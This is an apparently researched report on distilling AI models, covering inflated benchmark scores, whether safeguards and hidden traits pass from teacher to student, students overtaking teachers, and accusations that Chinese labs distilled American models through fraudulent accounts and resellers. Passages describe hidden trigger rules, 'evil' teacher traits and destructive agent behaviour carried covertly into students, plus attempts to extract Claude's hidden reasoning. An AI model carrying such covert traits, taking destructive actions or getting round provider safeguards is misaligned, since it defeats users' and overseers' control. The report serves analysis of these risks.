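A distilled model's benchmark scores can overstate its ability. A developer that knows which benchmarks its customers look at can ask the teacher for data that resemble them. Inflated scores can also pass from teacher to student unintentionally. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned teachers on benchmark questions and then had them write training data for other tasks. Knowledge associated with the benchmark still reached students that had never seen the questions. The teacher may pass on this knowledge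 by reproducing training examples it has memorized. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, got open models to produce near-copies of examples from their own post-training, so a student may be training partly on its teacher's original dataset. Their extraction method doesn't directly work on closed models.

Questions written after a model was trained can help show whether its earlier scores were inflated. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and 75% on the 2025 exam, which came out after its training. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) recorded 26 runs of the 1.5B student, which averaged 32.3% on the 2024 exam and 24.4% on the 2025 one. The student lost about 8 points and the teacher about 5. The 2024 scores could have been somewhat inflated, or the 2025 exam could have been harder, but both models kept most of their ability on new problems. The student's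 scores on the 2024 exam, which has only 30 problems, ranged from 20.0% to 43.3% across runs, so small differences between models may be noise.

The most direct challenge to the memorandum came a day later, when Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, reported results from ten private security tests. In each test, a model must find and exploit a real vulnerability without help; one test is an account takeover at a major American bank. The vulnerabilities aren't public, so a model can't have memorised them. GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. So did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. A Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop in compressed form beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

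This is good evidence that the followers' abilities in at least one field extend beyond public benchmarks, but weaker evidence about distillation. GLM 5.1 is only alleged to have learned from Opus 4.6, and its developers' own training may be what put it ahead. Ten scenarios in one field also can't establish that a model matches the original's full performance, and Lebovic doesn't claim they do. He notes that the small Qwen model could not simply replace Opus, and that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 still beat GLM 5.1. His results even support the objection for slightly older models, since the large Qwen 3.5 had good public scores but did far worse on his tests.

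So the memorandum is probably right about breadth. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on knowledge-heavy tasks. Yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Human voters were also poor at noticing missing knowledge in 2023. But when a follower has trained hard on a particular skill, a high benchmark score can reflect a real ability, including a dangerous one.

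### Dangerous capabilities and safeguards

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims, citing the company's own research, that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that performance on nearly every task depends on reasoning, so a student that learns to reason better becomes more capable even in fields the distiller never asked about.

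Anthropic published no models, tests or numbers with this finding, and it has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the explanation is plausible. Gudibande and colleagues found that student models gained nothing on tasks outside their training data, which seems to conflict with this explanation, but those students had no reasoning traces to learn from. If general reasoning transfers more easily than facts, distillation should increase danger most in fields where the student already has the knowledge but lacks the skill to use it.

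Anthropic also says that the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude do not transfer to a distilled model. Training on a model's answers can't copy many of these safeguards because they are separate systems run by the provider, such as classifiers that block requests, identity checks and account bans. Such systems can make a large difference. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in DeepSeek's jailbreak tests of R1, the company's risk control system cut the rate of unsafe responses from 85.9% to 4.3%.

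A student can copy refusals that developers have trained into the teacher itself, because they appear in its text. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's output, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. But a distiller who wants coding skill has little reason to collect refusals and can delete any that turn up.

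In an experiment in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, the teachers had a hidden rule to refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up the rule only weakly, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities picked up much more of it. Ordinary refusals also need a trigger, in their case a harmful request, so they too may transfer weakly through text when the data contain few of them. The claim that safeguards do not transfer is therefore right about external systems but too strong about trained behaviour, which a follower could keep if it wanted to.

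### Hidden traits

A student can pick up some of its teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher tells the teacher that it loves cats and asks it to continue sequences of random numbers. A filter removes any response that contains anything but numbers. The student trains on the remaining responses and is then more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

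The original explanation was that the teacher and student start from the same weights, so training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights towards the teacher's and passes on the preference. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) supports this with small networks that classify handwritten digits. When the teacher's weights had moved too far from the shared starting point, the student's accuracy dropped from about 50% to chance, although the teacher was still about 95% accurate.

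A follower that distils someone else's model almost never shares its starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much this matters, using number sequences and small open models. They counted a transfer when the student's preference for the animal was higher than in any of the control students:

| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs |
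|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur when the teacher and student don't share a starting point, but it is rarer and much weaker. A laboratory that distils its own models into each other therefore has more reason to worry about it than one that trains Qwen on Claude's answers.

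The effect also depends on the training method and the prompt. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest when that set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the prompt began with the same instructions as in training, and in 0.9% when it began with different ones. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is a fragile artifact. But Tang and colleagues produced it while training all of a small model's weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

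Other experiments suggest that small tests understate the problem. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on unrelated examples from a teacher instructed to be evil. The students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test prompts after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. Students also became better at mathematics after training only on number sequences from a teacher that had practised it. In other tests, traits passed between model families, although less clearly. Commercial distillation involves millions of exchanges, far more than any of these experiments.

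*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested whether agents pick up unsafe behaviour from their teachers. The teachers tended to take destructive actions, and their trajectories were filtered before the students saw them. Unsafe behaviour still rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, where the students' commands were actually executed, it rose by 20 points more than in a control group. Results varied widely between training runs. The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions but made destructive choices when their instructions were ambiguous.

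## Can a student overtake its teacher?

A student that only imitates its teacher can at best match it. But students have overtaken their teachers in many experiments, because their training also used something the teacher didn't supply, such as a check on the answers, a second teacher, ordinary text or the student's own attempts at a task. The biggest gains have come from reinforcement learning, which can work without a teacher.

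### The limit of imitation

The distillation loss compares the student's probabilities for the next word with the teacher's, and it is lowest when the two are equal. The toy teacher described earlier continues "The sky is" with blue, grey or green, at probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student with exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.80. If blue is the right answer, a student with probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 is better than its teacher, but its loss is higher, at 0.96, so further training pulls it back towards the teacher.

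Training on the teacher's text has the same effect on average, because the teacher writes "grey" two times in ten and the student learns to do so too. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, state the limit for on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores what the student writes. Write p for the student's next-token probabilities and q for the teacher's. The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far p is from q, and if the student is able to represent q:

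$$\arg\min_{p}\; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = q$$

A student that reaches this minimum succeeds at each task exactly as often as its teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly argues that a model that copies human solutions can do no better than those solutions and won't discover ways of reasoning that people don't use.

In practice, students don't reach the minimum of the distillation loss, so they don't match their teachers exactly. Most end up worse, as DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 did, but a few end up better.

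### Keeping only checked answers

A follower that can check answers doesn't have to imitate the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher solves a problem 30% of the time, eight tries produce at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The follower trains only on the correct solutions, so the student imitates what the teacher would write if it always got these problems right.

The chance of getting at least one correct solution depends on how often the teacher succeeds:

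| Teacher's success rate | 8 tries | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hard problems cost the follower more because the teacher needs more tries to solve them. A correct solution takes about 3 tries on average at a success rate of 30% and 100 tries at 1%, and a problem that the teacher never solves contributes nothing. The follower also has to limit how many correct solutions it keeps for each problem, or solutions to easy problems will far outnumber solutions to hard ones. In eight tries, a problem with a 90% success rate yields about 7 correct solutions on average, and one with a 5% rate yields 0.4.

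The result also depends on how answers are checked. A program that checks only the final answer will accept bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, and on a question with four options it will accept a quarter of random guesses. The student also has to apply what it learned to new problems, and it will get some of them wrong.

DeepSeek trained R1 on the same 800,000 filtered examples that it used for the distilled models. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the reasoning solutions among them came from a version of R1 that had already gone through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Nature version of DeepSeek's paper, gives scores before and after training on these examples. AIME rose from 74.0% to 78.1% and LiveCodeBench from 63.5% to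 64.6%, while MATH-500 fell from 95.9% to 95.4%. The new version did slightly better on two of the three benchmarks than the model that had written its reasoning examples. Filtering may not explain the whole gain, because the new data also included programming and general writing.

### Combining teachers

A student can be better overall than each of its teachers without beating any of them at what that teacher does best. Suppose one teacher scores 80 in mathematics and 50 in programming, and another scores the reverse, so each averages 65. A student that learns each subject from the better teacher, and scores 5 points lower than that teacher in each, averages 75. Having several teachers also helps within one subject if the student's developer checks their answers, because one teacher may sometimes solve a problem that another never does.

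*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two 4-billion-parameter specialists, one in mathematics and one in programming. An 8-billion-parameter student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation from both scored 46.5% in mathematics and 59.5% in programming, while the specialists scored 48.8% and 61.5% in their own fields. The student therefore combined both skills but stayed about 2 points behind the specialist in each.

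### Larger students and the capacity gap

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied how a student's quality depends on its teacher's. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They measured each model's loss on real text, where a lower loss means better prediction of the next token. A model trained in the ordinary way, without a teacher, has a loss of about:

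$$\tilde{L}_S = 1.22 + \left(\frac{3355}{N^{0.408}} + \frac{18186}{D^{0.431}}\right)^{0.452}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. No amount of either removes the 1.22, because text is never fully predictable. For a student that learns from a teacher with loss L<sub>T</sub>, they fitted a second formula to 697 distillation runs:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

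The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect copying, which is the product of three factors. The first grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. The second is close to 1 when the teacher's loss is much lower than the student would have reached alone, and close to 0 when it is much higher, because a capable student can copy a weak teacher almost perfectly. The third shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more data. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The fitted values are c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315, f₁ = 0.090, A = 2243, B = 24181, α = 0.321, β = 0.637 and γ = 0.764. The formula matches the measured losses to within about 1%.

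For a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training data, the formula gives:

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.37 |
| 2.4 | 2.42 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 |
| 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 |
| 1.4 | 2.35 |

A teacher with a loss of 2.4 leaves the student worse off than having no teacher. Better teachers help until their loss reaches about 1.7, and beyond that, improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues also measured it, finding that the student's probabilities moved further from the teacher's as the teacher improved. They attribute the gap to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends only partly on size. The last three rows of the table are extrapolations, because they assume teachers with losses below the 2.0 that the first formula gives for one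 of their largest teachers.

Every term in the second formula is positive, so it never predicts that a student will outperform its teacher. Some of the students that Busbridge and colleagues trained did outperform their teachers, which had at most 2.72 billion parameters. These students were larger than their teachers and trained on a large but limited amount of the teacher's data. With still more data, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. A larger student can represent everything its teacher does, so with enough examples it learns the teacher's errors too. Busbridge and colleagues do not explain why the student does better before that point. It may learn the teacher's regular patterns first and its individual mistakes later.

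Distillation did not outperform ordinary training when both had enough data or compute, even with the best possible teacher. It was more efficient only when a suitable teacher already existed or had other uses.

Mixing a teacher's predictions with real text reduces the risk of copying its errors. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pre-trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, using 24 teachers in turn. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.3%. The best mixture weighted this teacher's predictions at 20% and the real text at 80%. A teacher with the same size and training as the student raised accuracy by 1.5%.

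These are relative gains on an average score of about 40%, so they amount to roughly half a point. Lu and Liu also chose the best of several mixtures for each kind of evaluation, which probably inflates the results a little. The capacity gap appears again with their stronger teachers. An 8B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens improved the student's score by 4.3%, but one trained on 300 billion improved it by only 2.8%.

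### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

RLVR rewards correct answers instead of resemblance to a teacher, so the limit on imitation doesn't apply. DeepSeek tested how far this could go with R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without any example solutions. (The web pages used in pre-training did contain some answers written by other companies' models.)

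For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. An automatic check rewarded each attempt for being correct and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Training then compared each attempt's reward r with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive value makes an attempt more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. If all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 earn an extra point for being correct, the correct ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are equally wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has at least one success in only about 15% of such groups. Imitation is therefore useful preparation for RLVR, because it can raise a student's success rate enough for reinforcement learning to make quick progress.

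R1-Zero learned without that preparation. It made about 5.3 million attempts in 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question. Its reasoning grew longer during training, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of either.

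DeepSeek then made R1 by a route that alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. The scores in Guo and colleagues show what each stage added. AlpacaEval compares answers to everyday requests:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| R1, after a few thousand examples of reasoning | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
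| R1, after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| R1, after training on filtered answers | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero came within 2 points of the finished R1 in mathematics and beat it on GPQA's science questions. It was much worse at programming and everyday requests, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. The examples made R1's answers easier to read and the model useful for more tasks, but they were not necessary for strong mathematical reasoning.

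### Weaker teachers

A laboratory with the world's best model has no stronger teacher to learn from, so several studies from 2026 try to improve a model with weaker ones. They use the change that training made in the weaker teacher instead of copying the finished teacher.

Suppose a teacher model chooses the right answer 50% of the time before reinforcement learning and 70% afterwards. In ordinary distillation, the student is trained to match the 70%. It could instead be trained towards a target that applies the teacher's change twice. The right answer then gets a weight of 0.5 × (0.7/0.5)², or 0.98, and the wrong one 0.5 × (0.3/0.5)², or 0.18. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 84% and 16%. The method exaggerates bad changes as well as good ones, so it works only if the teacher's training mostly changed it for the better.

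Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Teacher Within*, used this kind of exaggeration on mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. They made a teacher by activating more parameters in a copy of the model and training that copy with RLVR. They then distilled the teacher into the original model, which often outperformed it without needing more compute to run than before.

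Yu and colleagues transferred a change from a small model to a larger one. At each position they took the raw scores z that the small specialist gives to every possible next token, subtracted the scores it gave before reinforcement learning, and added the difference to the larger model's own:

$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{student}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

The setting α controls how strongly the change applies. The 8B student learned from this artificial target, with these average scores:

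| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 8B student before distillation | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B specialist | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| 8B student, ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| 8B student, with the specialist's change | 51.8 | 60.9 |

The student overtook its teacher in mathematics but not in programming. The 4B specialist was smaller than the student but began far ahead of it in mathematics. A stricter test changed the student using the difference between two ordinary models, of 4 and 0.6 billion parameters, that were both worse than the student. The student's mathematics score still rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, and its programming score from 57.6% to 58.8%.

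Park and colleagues trained a student only to produce correct answers and used a weaker teacher to speed up the training. Their method enlarges the part of each reinforcement-learning update that lies along the direction of the teacher's earlier change, whether the update follows that change or opposes it. An 8B student reached its 4B teacher's level in 33 to 67% fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone, and then surpassed the teacher. With ordinary distillation, the student levelled off. In another experiment, four 4B specialists in different kinds of puzzle helped train a single 8B student, which eventually beat all four.

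### Do students learn to solve new problems?

A student's score can rise because it solves problems that used to be beyond it, or because it now gets right more often what it could already solve occasionally. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found mostly the second. It used on-policy distillation to train small Qwen3 models on mathematics, with an 8B model of the same family as the teacher and no reward for correct answers. Each model then made 32 or 48 attempts at every problem in three tests. When the models reasoned at length, the average results were:

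| Student | One try, before | Any of many tries, before | One try, after | Any of many tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 85.5% |
| 1.7B | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 0.6B | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 52.1% |

The teacher solved 85.7% of the problems in one try, and all three students scored well below that. In all 27 combinations of student, training method and test, the student's one-try score after distillation was no higher than the share of problems it could solve in many tries beforehand. Problems that a student had never solved before distillation accounted for at most an eighth of its improvement.

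The second ceiling leaves a student a lot of room to improve, because solving a problem at least once in 48 tries is much easier than solving it on the first. The last column gives stronger evidence of a limit, since the two smaller students could solve slightly fewer problems than before, even in many tries. But on AIME 2026, the hardest of the three tests, the share of problems the 4B student could solve in many tries rose from 40% to 70%. Apparently a student that is already fairly capable can learn to solve new problems by imitation.

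The smaller students struggled partly because they stopped finishing their responses. Early in training, they began to reason until they hit the length limit, often after writing down the correct value. At every point in a typical overlong response, the teacher gave stopping a probability of at most about one in ten million, so nothing in the training encouraged the student to stop. Distillation kept the stops that had led to right answers, of which the smallest student had few, and removed most of the others.

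These results are good evidence for the limit on imitation, at least in small models. They show little about how students can get past it, because these students learned from a single teacher, without checked answers or reinforcement learning.

### What applies to frontier models

R1-Zero is the only model in these experiments that was near the frontier of its time. Its base model has 671 billion parameters, while the students in the other studies had at most about 30 billion. R1-Zero is therefore the best evidence that a follower can reach a high level in mathematics without a teacher's solutions.

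When a follower learns from a stronger model, the limit on imitation should hold at any scale because it comes from the training loss. Text from one teacher can at best bring the follower up to that teacher's level. To go further, the follower needs automatic checks on its work, other teachers or its own reinforcement learning. A follower is most likely to get ahead in mathematics, programming and computer security, where much of the work can be checked reliably. GLM 5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher, in Lebovic's security tests, which would fit this pattern. Overtaking a teacher should be harder in legal advice and business strategy, which have no such automatic checks.

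The numbers in *Distillation Scaling Laws* don't apply directly to distilling reasoning from a closed model. They measure how well small models predict web text, and the web text that Busbridge and colleagues used is a poor basis for testing reasoning. Their students also learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which a closed API doesn't provide. The researchers expect their broader findings to hold for students trained on text alone, but they haven't tested this. The capacity gap may matter less to a follower whose own model is nearly as capable as the teacher. It probably doesn't disappear, because in one 2026 comparison the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student.

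The methods for learning from weaker teachers also need the teachers' probabilities, so they don't work on a closed model through an API. But the teachers can be small models that a laboratory trains itself or downloads, so both a company at the frontier and a follower with no access to a stronger model could use these methods. Yu et al. and Park et al. tested the methods on students with 8 billion parameters, and neither study shows how much of the gains would remain in a model a hundred times larger.

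## Who has been accused of distilling whose models, and on what evidence?

Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies have accused eight Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation. They have a good case that these companies used American models against the rules, but it rests mostly on private logs that outsiders can't check. Public evidence of what the companies did with the models' output is weaker, and the agencies' account of how DeepSeek trained R1 can't be right as written.

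### The accusations in order

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, traces the public accusations to that month, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of this, but gave no details. It gave a fuller account to a House committee on China in February 2026. According to Just Security, an online law journal, OpenAI claimed that people at DeepSeek had written software to collect answers from American models automatically for distillation, and had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions.

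Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed about four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax, less than 1% to DeepSeek, and the rest to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Some of the DeepSeek requests were for acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

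The US government took up the complaint in April. A White House memorandum of 23 April, quoted in the legal publication Lawfare, blamed foreign entities "principally based in China". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also warned that distillation could strip out the guardrails meant to keep a model's answers neutral and truthful, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable asked American diplomats to raise the problem with other governments. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

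On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, accusing Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic cited 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argued that distillation would help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic does not offer to the general public.

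In July, the Trump administration claimed that Moonshot had trained its new model, Kimi K3, on Claude Fable. Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, saying in an interview that it was too early to tell (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

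Three more accusations followed in September. Anthropic accused seven laboratories: the three accused in February, Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China. In an advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, Z.ai's most recent teacher models in the advisory were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, ten weeks after Brockman's interview.

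Since then, new allegations have come from press reports. In late October, International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. A month later, Reuters reported that Moonshot had started distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If both reports are right, better defences at one laboratory shifted some of the distillation to other laboratories' models.

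### The figures and their overlaps

| Accuser | Accused | Period | Volume | Capability sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from January 2025 | DeepSeek | – | – | The whole training process |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | – | 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, replies that avoid censorship |
| | Moonshot | – | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| | MiniMax | – | 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
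| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | – |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | Reasoning |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | Reasoning, data cleaning, computer security |
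| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | Coding sessions, grading |
| | SenseTime | – | Bought transcripts | – |
| | MiniMax | – | – | – |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | – | Reasoning, law, writing, agents |
| | Moonshot | From mid-2025 | – | Software engineering, mathematics |
| | Alibaba | Late 2025 | – | Software engineering, customer service, images |
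| | MiniMax | Late 2025 | – | Reasoning, software engineering |
| | StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | – | Coding, agents |
| | Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens | – |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Moonshot | – | "Wide-scale" | – |

Adding up the figures for one company could count the same exchanges twice. Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba both include 1 May to 5 June. At most 28.8 million exchanges fell in those five weeks, so if Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million came in the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. Either Alibaba's use more than tripled, mostly after Anthropic had complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

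The numbers also don't measure how many training examples a company obtained. An agent sends a new request at each step of a task, so one long session can produce dozens of exchanges. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were requests to clean up text that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent Claude their own customers' requests, and wanted answers whether or not they could also train on them.

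### How the companies got access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers known as transfer stations. Resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities, often with fake or stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. They then pass on their customers' requests to Claude. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller moves the traffic to another. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. The NSA, CISA and FBI say companies also reached the models through cloud providers and aggregators, which sell many developers' models over one connection and hide who the customer is.

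According to Anthropic, MiniMax became a reseller itself by setting up a service through a shell company with no visible link to it. The service offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations for training. SenseTime bought its transcripts from data vendors, which got them from apps and routing services that had recorded their users' exchanges with Claude. A company that buys transcripts needs no account with the teacher model's provider, and the purchase doesn't appear in the provider's logs.

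Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as the work of their own models, and saved exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is no more than an ordinary user might send. By contrast, at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests in a day, or around 850 each.

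Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models but saved the sessions and replayed them to Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free partly to gather these sessions, because most of the replaying began as the free trial was ending.

Customers probably did not know that Anthropic was receiving their data. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company submitted what looked like Kimi internal code and working passwords. Someone Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese military asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of one person. DeepSeek forwarded requests that exposed the login details for a Russian government database.

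Anthropic also reports that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu obtained some of Claude's reasoning, which is normally hidden or summarised. It says it blocked most attempts in one large trial, but that some succeeded.

### How the accusers identified the companies

A request from a reseller's account does not identify the lab behind it, so Anthropic first looked for accounts that acted together. One prompt asking for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

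This kind of pattern can show that one customer controls many accounts, but not who the customer is. To identify the customers, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, metadata (information sent along with each request) and other companies that had seen the same activity. It says the metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In MiniMax's case, the timing of the campaign also fitted the company's published product plans.

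Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This alone doesn't prove distillation, because an ordinary customer might also switch to a better model the next day. But together with the repetitive prompts and the product plans, it suggests that MiniMax had a system that could collect training data from any teacher model.

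Some of the accused laboratories also left evidence by using Claude to write their software. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor its training runs, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models. Claude needs code or descriptions of the project to do such work, so Anthropic may have seen much more of these projects than a list of accounts would show.

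Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions, and it is hard to think of a better explanation for metadata that pointed to researchers at several laboratories. The amount of traffic attributed to each company is less certain. Several companies shared the same resellers, so some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic has to divide the traffic from each shared account among these companies, and it has not published a method for doing so.

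Outsiders can't repeat the analysis either. In the same September report, Anthropic listed web domains and an IP address that others could look up for a network of fake dating apps, but it listed none for the distillation campaigns. It may have good reasons, since details could teach resellers how to avoid detection, and it says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories and the authorities. Because of that sharing, though, Anthropic, the other laboratories and the US agencies are not fully independent witnesses. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and in its February report it used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips.

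### Access is not proof of training

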